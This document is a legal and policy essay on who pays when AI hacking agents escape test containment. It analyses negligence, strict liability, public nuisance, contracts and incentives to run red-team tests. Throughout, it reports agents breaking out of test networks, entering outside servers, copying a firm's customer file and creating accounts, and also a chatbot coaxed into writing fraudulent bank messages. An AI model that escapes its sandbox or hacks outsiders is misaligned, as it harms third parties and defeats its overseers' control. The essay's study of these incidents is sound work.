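Marlow Freight, the haulage firm whose server an escaped agent entered, would struggle to prove that anyone at the AI company intended the break-in, but a negligence claim does not require intent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Marlow must show that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Breach is probably the easiest of these to argue, and the last is the hardest because Marlow lost data and money but suffered no physical damage.

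### How much care a test requires

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under his test, now called the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose that properly isolating a test network costs $1 million and would prevent any escape, and that an escape would cost outsiders $100 million. If the chance of an escape is 2%, the expected loss is $2 million, so a tester that skips isolation to save $1 million is already careless. If an agent then escapes and the tester learns that the chance is nearer 20%, the expected loss rises to $20 million, and the tester must now take precautions costing up to that amount, ten times as much as before.

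Precautions rarely remove the whole risk, so the cost of each one should be compared with the harm it prevents. If the $1 million precaution only cut the chance of escape from 2% to 1.5%, it would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, and the tester could reasonably skip it. Similarly, an earlier escape does not permanently raise the standard, because P falls again once the tester has closed the route and checked the repair.

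The burden of a precaution also includes any information the test loses because of it. If AISI had closed the internet connection in its July test, the results would have been less informative. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage of negligence over stricter rules, because a court can weigh benefits to people other than the defendant. A tester would still have to show why it needed the whole internet rather than a copy of a few hundred sites.

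Juries do not usually do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Following an industry's usual practice is not a safe defence either. Hand held in 1932 that tugboats should have carried radios even though most of their competitors had none.

### Proving the breach and its effects

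Marlow knows that the agent got in, but not what the company did to contain it. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that without examining the car's data.

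Ramakrishnan would build a similar rule for AI models. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime, the claimant could go to the jury with no further evidence of carelessness. A more aggressive version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The rule needs some adjustment for hacking tests, where the agent is assigned to break into computers and the malfunction is that it left the exercise. The inference of carelessness would be strong if the test network had a working internet connection, but weaker if the agent had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

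Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. The second requirement is easily met here, because a hacking agent is isolated to prevent it from hacking others. The first depends on which precaution Marlow says was missing. If the agent copied the customer file within two minutes, a guard who checked the logs every hour could not have prevented that, but might have stopped the agent before it created the extra account.

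California's section 1714.46 largely bars the company from arguing that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. The company could still argue that Marlow's weak password contributed to the loss. If a jury found Marlow 30% responsible, the state's comparative fault rule would reduce Marlow's damages by 30%.

### Stolen data and clean-up costs

American courts recognise no general duty to avoid accidentally causing purely financial loss. A loss is purely financial if it does not result from injury to the claimant or physical damage to the claimant's property. The rule exists mainly because financial losses spread widely. One closed bridge can cost thousands of businesses money, and judges have found no obvious point at which to cut off liability.

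In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1973, a contractor cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches that it could not melt. California's Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in 2019, after a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses sued for lost trade but could not recover it, because the leak had not damaged their property.

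The rule covers much of what an escaped agent is likely to do:

| What happens to the outsider | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down a cold store and the food spoils | Recoverable, with the profit on that food |
| The agent deletes or corrupts files | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is physical property |
| The agent copies files, and the owner pays investigators | Doubtful without physical damage or a special relationship with the tester |
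| The owner's customers lose business while its systems are down | Usually not recoverable |

Marlow's claim in negligence for its $30,000 investigation is doubtful. The agent copied the customer file but left the original where it was. Marlow could argue that the new account physically altered its server, but that is a small change to support a $30,000 claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers clean-up costs but requires intentional access. If the access was unintentional, a firm in Marlow's position may be unable to recover those costs under either the Act or negligence, even though negligence does not require intent.

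*Trespass to chattels*, or interfering with someone's belongings, does not fill the gap. Houston law professor Gabriel Weil lists it among the intentional torts in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), so intent becomes an issue again. California's Supreme Court also held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a claim over a computer requires harm to the machine or its functioning.

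Some courts have made exceptions for data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed employees to sue a medical centre that had collected their personal details and failed to protect them from thieves. But the defendant in that case was the organisation that held the data. Marlow's customers could use the same reasoning to sue Marlow over a break-in, and Marlow might then owe them money that it could not recover from the tester.

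Ramakrishnan calls the general difficulty a "remedial black hole" and wants judges to fix it. Developers would owe a duty to take care that their agents do nothing that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, and the duty would cover financial loss. Hacking closely fits that description. Limiting the duty to such conduct would also address the old worry about endless claims, at least where the claimant owns the computer. Customers further down the line would presumably still have no remedy. But judges would have to create this duty, and a careful lawyer for a tester would not yet treat it as law.

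Product liability does not help much either. It can make a seller pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but Ramakrishnan points out that it generally does not cover models that a developer uses internally. A model being tested before release has not been sold to anybody. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and covers destroyed or corrupted data. But it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a haulage firm would get nothing for a copied customer list.

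### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, Marlow would not need to show that the tester had been careless. The White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the standard those lawsuits apply matters a good deal.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI is an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which he defines as an uncommon one that can create large risks to others even when people are careful. Porcaro (2026) makes the same argument about testing in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* and calls the Hugging Face break-in "a perfect example". He reasons that if nobody can fully remove the risk, courts should not have to work through cutting-edge research to decide how much care was reasonable.

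Weil also argues that strict liability would make people consider how much of an activity they do, which courts may overlook in negligence cases. A truck driver who takes a longer road for the view puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would call the detour negligent. Strict liability would make the driver weigh the extra risk against the view. Similarly, a court hearing a negligence claim over a test will ask how well the company contained its agents, but it may not ask whether the company needed 5,000 runs when 500 would have answered the question.

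Ramakrishnan rejects the stronger form of this argument, that the decision to undertake a dangerous activity can never itself be negligent. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In an English case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, it should not be played there. By that reasoning, a court could find it negligent to run a highly capable hacking agent on the open internet at all, however closely staff watched it. This answers Weil on reckless experiments, but it is a weaker reply to him when the choice is one of degree, such as between 500 runs and 5,000.

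#### Would courts accept it?

Courts would probably not yet impose strict liability for harm done by a test. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that they are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm, not of financial loss or data theft. The haulage firm would therefore face the same obstacle as in a negligence claim.

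The escapes of 2026 also fit the doctrine less well than they first appear. In a 1990 case about a leaking railway tank car, a federal appeals court refused to treat shipping a toxic chemical as abnormally dangerous, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak and negligence law was enough to encourage such care. Anthropic could have found its open connection by checking for one. OpenAI's agents are a better example for Weil because they found ways through barriers, though OpenAI had several warnings first.

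On 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed a narrower rule to a Senate subcommittee, which would impose strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The rule would cover an agent that shut down a hospital but not one that copied a company's files. For the second kind of case, Ohm suggested a new right to sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by their agents, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (2026). He thought existing negligence claims might also apply, but expected "a lot of confusing case law".

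#### Careful and careless testers

Strict liability still gives testers a financial reason to take care, despite the common objection that it makes careful and careless testers alike pay after an accident. If an escape would cost a tester $100 million in liability, a tester with good containment and a 2% chance of an escape expects to pay $2 million, while one with poor containment and a 20% chance expects to pay $20 million. But the careful tester can no longer avoid liability by showing that it took care, and that may be enough to make it give up a test that mostly benefits other people.

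The objection is stronger when a possible loss exceeds everything the tester owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can buy one of three safety programmes. The first three columns below give his figures, and the last two follow from them (all money is in millions of dollars):

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus developer's own expected loss under strict liability |
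|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability it therefore chooses the basic programme, which costs it 10 plus an expected loss of 50. A negligence rule does better if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer could then spend 50 and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on his own numbers the incentive is too small for the comprehensive one. A developer would have to spend 200 on it to escape liability, when the basic programme and its expected loss total only 60.

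Neither rule is enough when the defendant could not pay. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the notice of a 2026 talk, describes Weil's answer, a framework in which developers must carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, with punitive damages for uninsurable risks. An insurer that would have to pay the claim has reason to charge less for better containment, which would restore some of the reward for care if insurers can tell good containment from bad.

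### Public nuisance

California's claim against OpenAI avoids both the financial-loss rule and the problem of finding a compensable victim, because the state does not sue for anyone's losses. It asks the court to order the defendant to end a *public nuisance*, a remedy called *abatement*. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right the public holds in common. The traditional examples are blocking a highway, polluting a river and storing gunpowder in a town.

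California's Civil Code defines nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in creating it.

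The state will probably find it hardest to show interference with a public right. A break-in at Hugging Face violates that company's private rights, and break-ins at more companies only add more private violations. The California Attorney General therefore describes a wider danger to "any computer or network connected to the internet". He also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves against unsafe experiments. On that view, OpenAI's testing resembles the gunpowder store, which was a nuisance even before it exploded. OpenAI can reply that adding slightly to the risks of an already dangerous internet does not substantially interfere with anybody's use of it.

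Courts have ruled both ways in cases from other industries. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that three paint companies pay to clean up lead paint in homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company had no control over its drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI could not make that argument about a test, because the agents were running on its own systems and it could have switched them off.

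Whether the interference was unreasonable depends on weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so OpenAI can argue that hacking tests make released models safer. Even if the tests are useful, the state need only argue that OpenAI could have run them more safely. The state must also show that there is still a nuisance to abate. OpenAI will cite the safeguards it has added since July, and California will presumably cite the alleged 80 losses of control and OpenAI's continued development of stronger models.

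For other testers, this claim matters mainly because it can succeed before anybody suffers a loss that negligence law would recognise. But only a public body can bring it or, under the Civil Code, a private person whom the nuisance has injured in some special way. A company whose agent escapes once, into one server, faces little risk from it.

### Dividing the bill between developer and evaluator

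When a contracted evaluator runs the test, Marlow can sue the evaluator, the developer or both. In California, defendants who share responsibility for an injury are jointly liable for economic losses, so the claimant can collect the full amount from either. Suppose a jury finds Marlow blameless, sets recoverable losses at $1 million, and puts 70% of the fault on the evaluator and 30% on the developer. If the evaluator has only $200,000, Marlow can collect the other $800,000 from the developer, although the developer's 30% share is only $300,000.

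Each side's share of the liability would depend heavily on who controlled the environment. In the incidents involving Anthropic and Irregular, both companies had some opportunity to check for an internet connection. A contract that named one person to make that check before each run, and one person with the power to stop the run, would prevent some escapes and make it easier to assign blame for the rest.

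The parties can also agree on an *indemnity*, a promise by one to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues. Contracts for frontier testing are mostly confidential, but published terms for ordinary customers tend to favour the developer. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require a business to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims arising from the business's use of the service. An evaluator that tested on those terms would have to cover the victim's claim against OpenAI as well as the one against itself. California courts are usually reluctant to read a general indemnity clause as covering the indemnified party's own active negligence, so the evaluator would have a partial defence if such negligence by OpenAI had caused the escape.

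For a small evaluator, a negotiated indemnity from the developer is worth far more. The developer has more money, chose the model and its safeguards, and gets most of the commercial benefit of the test. But if the developer promised to cover everything, the evaluator would have less reason to check its own network. A sensible compromise would exclude losses caused by the evaluator's failure to follow agreed containment steps, or require the evaluator to pay the first part of any claim.

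An indemnity in the developer's favour is worth only what the evaluator can pay, and ordinary business insurance adds little. The standard American general liability policy covers damage to "tangible property" and states that electronic data is not tangible property. Verisk, which drafts much of the standard wording, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An evaluator would therefore need professional or cyber cover that extends to harm its own agents do to other people's systems. Insurers may find such cover hard to price. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that opaque models and unpredictable failures complicate foreseeability and causation, on which a liability claim depends.

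Strict liability would also change this bargain. A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness, but American courts make an exception for abnormally dangerous work. If hacking tests fell into that category, a developer could not avoid liability by sending its riskiest tests to a poorly funded outside firm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, has drafted a model state bill that would classify development, training and release by "a frontier AI developer" as abnormally dangerous. That wording does not mention contracted evaluators.

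### Suing a state institute

AISI is not immune from being sued in the UK. It is part of a government department, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally lets people sue the Crown for its employees' torts as they could sue a private employer. A British firm harmed by one of AISI's agents would need to prove negligence and overcome the same rule on financial loss. AISI's public purpose would affect what a court considered reasonable, but would not defeat the claim by itself.

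An American harmed by an AISI test would do better to sue in London than in the United States. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from lawsuits in American courts, with an exception for some torts that cause injury or damage in the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that this exception applies only if the whole tort took place in the United States. Ethiopia's government had allegedly infected an American citizen's computer in Maryland with spyware, but the court held that the tort had begun abroad. An agent that AISI launched from Britain would raise the same problem.

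American government testers have more protection at home. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows negligence claims against the United States, but not over decisions that involve judgement about policy. That exclusion might well cover a decision to give an agent open internet access because realistic results matter to national security, but it would not cover skipping a connection check that the agency's own rules required. In 1972, in a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not permit strict liability even for ultrahazardous activities. If courts began to treat hacking tests as abnormally dangerous, a private evaluator would have to pay for an accident even if it had taken every reasonable step to prevent it, while a federal agency running the same test would not.

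## When test results become evidence against the tester

A negligence claim depends heavily on what the defendant knew or should have known, and a developer's own test results are often the best evidence of both. Suppose that in March a developer's red team finds that its new chatbot can easily be coaxed into writing convincing messages impersonating someone's bank. The team writes a report that rates the fault as serious. The developer adds a filter that stops most such messages and releases the chatbot in April. In June, Ruth Hale, who lost $80,000 to one of these messages, sues the developer.

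### How the report gets to court

Hale's lawyers can request the report without knowing that it exists. Discovery in a federal lawsuit covers any unprivileged document that is relevant to a claim or defence, if the request is proportionate to the case. The lawyers would ask for every test of the chatbot's ability to help with fraud. They would probably also get the messages in which staff argued about the report and the record of the meeting that approved the release. If a contracted evaluator ran the test, the lawyers could send the evaluator a *subpoena*, a compulsory demand that can be sent to people and organisations outside the lawsuit. State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas during an investigation, before suing anyone.

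The developer can ask the judge for a protective order to keep sensitive details, such as the exact prompts, out of public view. Hale's lawyers would normally still see them.

Lawyers cannot always show a jury what they have obtained, because the rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. But a company's own statements are admissible against it, including those its employees make about their work, so a court would readily admit the red team's report. An outside evaluator's report is harder to use as proof that the fault existed, unless the developer adopted the findings as its own. Hale could still use it to show that somebody had warned the developer, because that use does not depend on whether the warning was correct.

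The report would help Hale prove that the fraud was foreseeable. It could also expose the developer to *punitive damages*, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California, she would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. She would also have to connect that disregard to a senior person at the company. A report addressed to the executive who approved the release could help her prove both.

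The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and the company could have fixed it for no more than about $15 a car. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The Supreme Court has since held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, so Hale could probably not get much more than $720,000. That is a small sum for a large developer, but the total would be much larger if thousands of people had lost money in the same way.

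The same report can also help the defence. It shows that the developer looked for the fault, rated it honestly and acted on it. A jury might well decide that a filter that stopped most of the messages was reasonable care. Ford's tests were so damaging because the company had learned of a cheap repair and not made it.

A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve its records. If it destroys electronic files to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume the files were unfavourable. But no general rule of evidence requires a company to create those records. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, quotes a 1987 Wall Street Journal article about teaching companies which documents "never to create in the first place".

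A company sued in Europe might still have to disclose the report. English courts usually require each side to disclose documents that harm its own case. Most continental countries have nothing like American discovery, but the European Union's new product liability directive lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

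### What the developer can keep back

The developer's lawyers would first look at *attorney–client privilege*, which protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so Hale's lawyers could question the engineers under oath about what the chatbot had done even if the report were privileged. A related rule protects *work product*, material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A court can still order disclosure of factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

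A developer that runs a red-team exercise before every release needs the results to decide whether to release the product, so the exercise fits neither rule well, even if the developer copies a lawyer into the emails.

Courts have worked through a similar problem in lawsuits over data breaches. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate. In 2020, a federal magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. It had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The retailer Target did better in 2015 because it had set up two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers. The judge let it withhold most of the documents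 from the second. An AI developer could copy Target, but the ordinary investigation would still produce unprivileged records of much the same facts.

Trying to keep a report privileged can also make it less useful for safety. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often restricted who could read an investigator's findings, and sometimes told the investigator to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. At an AI company, the engineer who could fix a fault might never see the findings about it. A company that gives the report to a regulator usually loses the privilege against everyone else too, because most federal appeals courts do not allow selective waiver. Publication certainly ends the privilege, so OpenAI could not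 use it to keep its published account of the Hugging Face break-in out of the complaints that now rely on that account.

#### Repairs after an accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to fix a fault while a victim was suing over it. California's state courts, which are hearing the main lawsuits over the break-in, apply a similar rule.

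The protection is narrow. It covers only measures that the defendant takes after the injury, so it would not keep out the filter that the developer added in March, before Hale lost her money. It does not prevent discovery, and a plaintiff can use a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Several federal appeals courts have also refused to extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair.

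Based on the timeline in OpenAI's report, the rule would probably cover the company's decision to disable the ExploitGym test on 20 July 2026, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It would not cover the repairs of 5 and 6 July, which came before the attack. Those repairs may be useful to both sides, since they show that OpenAI knew about the takeover of its package service and responded to it.

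#### A privilege for self-criticism

Some defendants have asked for a broader protection, the *self-critical analysis privilege*, which would cover honest internal reviews even if no lawyer was involved. It began with a 1970 case in Washington, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, in which a judge protected the minutes of meetings where doctors reviewed their colleagues' work. He reasoned that doctors would stop being candid if patients could use the minutes in malpractice suits. In 1994, a federal judge in Florida extended a limited version to a company's review of its past pollution.

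Few courts have followed. A California appeals court rejected the privilege in 1996 because the state's Evidence Code does not let judges invent new ones. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine pre-accident safety reviews. It thought companies would keep holding such reviews anyway, mainly because finding hazards helps them avoid lawsuits.

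The *Dowling* court offered no data for this prediction. An economist's analysis published the same year gives reasons to think the prediction is only sometimes right.

### Shavell on the incentive to find out

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered a firm that can pay to learn how dangerous its activity is. This knowledge lets the firm match its precautions to the danger, but whether the firm wants it depends on the liability rule.

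Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it has investigated the risk. It therefore saves the full cost of any harm that investigating would prevent, so it will investigate whenever that is worthwhile for society. Under negligence rules, the incentive to investigate depends on how a court treats ignorance. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) describes a rule that Shavell calls "complete" negligence, which gives the firm a strong reason to investigate because failing to do so is itself negligent, however careful the firm was otherwise.

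A court could instead judge the firm only by what it actually knew. In a passage that Wagner quotes, Shavell concludes that the firm may then refuse information "no matter how cheaply" it could get it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's agents can escape containment. If they can, they will cause $40 million of harm to outsiders unless the developer pays $5 million for live monitoring. Without a test, the expected harm is $4 million, so the developer can reasonably decide not to buy the monitoring. If a test shows that the agents can escape, the expected harm rises to $40 million, and skipping the monitoring would be negligent. Testing therefore adds 10% of $5 million, or $500,000, to the developer's expected costs. The developer would refuse even a free test, although the test would reduce society's expected costs from $4 million to $500,000.

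Insurance complicates this. Shavell assumed a firm that cares only about its average costs, whereas Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider one that also dislikes uncertainty and can buy liability insurance. If such a firm does not investigate, it pays a premium based on the average danger. If it does, it might find that its activity is unusually dangerous, which would make its premium and precautions cost more. Under both strict liability and complete negligence, the fear of that result can outweigh the benefit of choosing better precautions. The problem is partly how the policy is designed. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, under strict liability, an insurer can restore the incentive to investigate by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to policyholders that investigate, find a serious danger and take extra precautions. An insurer that only raised an evaluator's premium after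 every worrying result would encourage the evaluator to look less closely.

American law seems closer to basing negligence on what a manufacturer should have known than on what it actually knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must test its product and keep up with the science about it. But a plaintiff may be unable to prove that the product caused the harm, or may never find out who made it. The chance that a fault the manufacturer didn't test for leads to liability can therefore be well below 100%, even where the law requires testing.

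### An illustration with numbers

The following model is a simplified illustration, and its figures do not describe any real company. A fault exists with probability *p* and would cause a loss of *H*. A test costs *c* and always finds the fault if there is one, and the firm then repairs it at a cost of *k*. If the firm does not test, it cannot repair the fault. It then has to pay for the loss with probability *q*, which is the chance that the victims trace the harm to the firm, sue and win. The firm compares the expected cost of testing with the expected cost of remaining ignorant, and tests only if

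c + pk < pqH

Suppose a system has a 10% chance (*p*) of a flaw that would cause $200 million in harm (*H*), a repair costs $15 million (*k*) and a test costs $2 million (*c*). The expected cost of testing is $3.5 million, which is the $2 million test plus a 10% chance of the $15 million repair. Testing saves society an expected $20 million in harm, but it saves the firm only *q* × $20 million in liability, where *q* is the chance that victims win compensation. The firm therefore tests only if *q* is greater than 3.5 ÷ 20, or 0.175. If victims could win compensation in only one case out of ten, the firm would skip testing even though the expected benefit to society is nearly six times the expected cost.

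Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the test itself causes a $300 million loss that the firm pays for. This adds $3 million to the expected cost of testing and raises the threshold to 6.5 ÷ 20, or 0.325. The test is still clearly worthwhile, since its expected cost is $6.5 million and it saves $20 million.

The accident matters so much because the firm always pays for it, but pays for an untested fault only some of the time. If victims of the test had the same chance *q* of recovering their losses as victims of the product, the firm would test whenever 3.5 + 3*q* was less than 20*q*, which means whenever *q* was above about 0.21. In practice, an accident during a test is probably easier to trace, because the tester has logs of what the agent did.

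So far the test results have not harmed the firm in court, because the firm repairs every fault it finds. AI developers often cannot repair every fault. Hale's chatbot still wrote some fraudulent messages after the developer installed a filter. Suppose one repair in five fails, and victims then have a 90% chance of winning because of the report. This adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × $200 million, or $3.6 million, to the basic cost of testing. If punitive damages doubled the bill for those failures, the added cost would be $7.2 million.

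| Situation | Firm's expected cost of testing | Firm tests only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs always work, and the test is harmless | $3.5 million | 0.175 |
| The test has a 1% chance of causing a $300 million loss | $6.5 million | 0.325 |
| The test is harmless, but one repair in five fails | $7.1 million | 0.355 |
| One repair in five fails, and punitive damages double the bill | $10.7 million | 0.535 |

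Even with imperfect repairs, the test benefits society because it costs $3.5 million and reduces expected harm from $20 million to $4 million. Using results as evidence therefore deters testing most where faults are hard to repair completely and victims would otherwise struggle to win in court.

#### If failing to test is negligent

Courts could raise *q* by treating the failure to test as negligence. Suppose *q* is currently 0.1 because victims can rarely show that the firm should have known about the fault. The firm then expects to pay $2 million if it does not test, which is less than the cost of testing in every row of the table. If *q* rose to 0.5, the firm would expect to pay $10 million if it did not test, so it would test in all but the last row.

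Under a negligence rule, a firm that contained its test carefully might also owe nothing for the accident, which would bring its cost back down to $3.5 million. That could encourage too much testing. If the chance of a $300 million accident were 6% instead of 1%, the test would cost society an expected $21.5 million and save only $20 million. A careful firm would still expect to pay just $3.5 million and would run the test, unless a court held that running such a dangerous test was negligent in itself. This is consistent with Bajtelsmit and Thistle's result that the private value of information under negligence is greater than its value to society.

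#### Under strict liability

If the firm must pay for every fault, *q* is 1. The firm then compares $6.5 million with $20 million and tests, even though it must also pay for any accident. This is also the best choice for society, as Shavell's analysis predicts.

Even under strict liability, *q* would be below 1 in practice, because victims would still have to prove that the firm's product caused their loss. If only one in four could prove it, *q* would be 0.25 and the firm would not run a test with a 1% chance of an accident. A small company that could not pay for the harm would also have much less reason to test than the model suggests.

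### What happened with toxic products

Wagner argued that American courts had discouraged chemical companies from studying the long-term effects of their products. A person with cancer who sues a manufacturer needs research showing that its chemical can cause that cancer. If nobody has done the research, the case usually fails, which she calls "immunity for ignorance". If the manufacturer has done it and found a danger, the victim can use those findings in court. Thorough testing can be a defence in some states, but the manufacturer may lose it if a jury decides that its tests fell slightly short of the best available.

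In 1984, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found no toxicity information for about 80% of an estimated 48,523 unregulated chemicals on the market. It could not make a full health assessment of any of them. Testing was no more common for chemicals produced in large quantities.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that lawsuits were the main cause. Only 25% of drugs and 38% of pesticides and their ingredients had no toxicity information. Manufacturers of these products could also be sued, but regulators generally required them to test before selling. Companies without that requirement had reasons besides lawsuits not to test. A study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s, customers rarely noticed whether anyone had done one, and competitors selling the same chemical could use the results for free.

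Wagner also collected data on 43 chemicals. She started with 109 that companies had to report under a federal right-to-know law and that seemed to have little safety information, then dropped those whose names were hard to search consistently. For each remaining chemical, she counted the patents that mentioned it, the safety studies on it, and the published court decisions about harm from it. The number of patents, her measure of investment in innovation, had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies (0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The number of court decisions correlated very strongly (0.94) with the number of epidemiological studies, which look for disease in groups of people.

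Wagner treats the second figure as evidence that research attracts lawsuits, but lawsuits could also attract research, or a chemical that harms many people could attract both. The figure is also weak evidence about companies' own tests. Of the 195 human studies whose authorship she could check, 95% came from universities or research institutions. Long-term laboratory studies, which a manufacturer could more easily do itself, had no apparent correlation with court decisions. Wagner acknowledges that there is no way to prove that liability rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hazards.

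Her case studies are better evidence that companies sometimes choose not to investigate. A senior scientist at A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, wrote in a memo that the company lacked adequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. Robins kept selling it without doing the tests. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons. When a toxic shock case came to trial, the company had still not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection, and its experts testified that no study had proved a link. But these are well-known disasters, so they cannot show how often companies that feared lawsuits tested anyway.

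A test can also be costly to a company even when its product is fairly safe. Lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, rose sharply after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1983, and scientists came to think the drug was at most a weak cause of them. A red team that reports an ambiguous result creates a similar risk for the developer.

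#### How far the comparison goes

Wagner limits her argument to harm that appears long after exposure and has many possible causes. If a product injures someone immediately, the victim can usually prove the cause without the manufacturer's research. The Hugging Face break-in was more like an immediate injury. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI would not have been safe from a lawsuit merely because it had never tested its agents. Other AI harms are closer to the kind Wagner describes. A fraud victim may never learn which model wrote the message, and a person whose mental health worsens over months of talking to a chatbot will have trouble separating its influence from other causes. Ignorance of the risk would protect a developer better in those cases.

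Developers also control much of the relevant research, because they decide who can test an unreleased model and can influence what evaluators publish. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability through this kind of control. Wagner (2004) also argued that companies with a lot at stake will pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

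In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Lin (2010) proposed that courts treat a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, without requiring proof of physical injury. California is using the same doctrine against OpenAI, alleging that it ran its tests too dangerously. A developer facing both arguments would have to run tests and run them safely.

The law professor Alexandra Lahav has suggested a "knowledge remedy", under which courts could make defendants produce the missing research. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* objects that Lahav ignores the extensive testing that drug companies already have to do, and that a single epidemiological study rarely demonstrates causation. The second objection is weaker for AI agents, because a single escape shows that an agent can escape.

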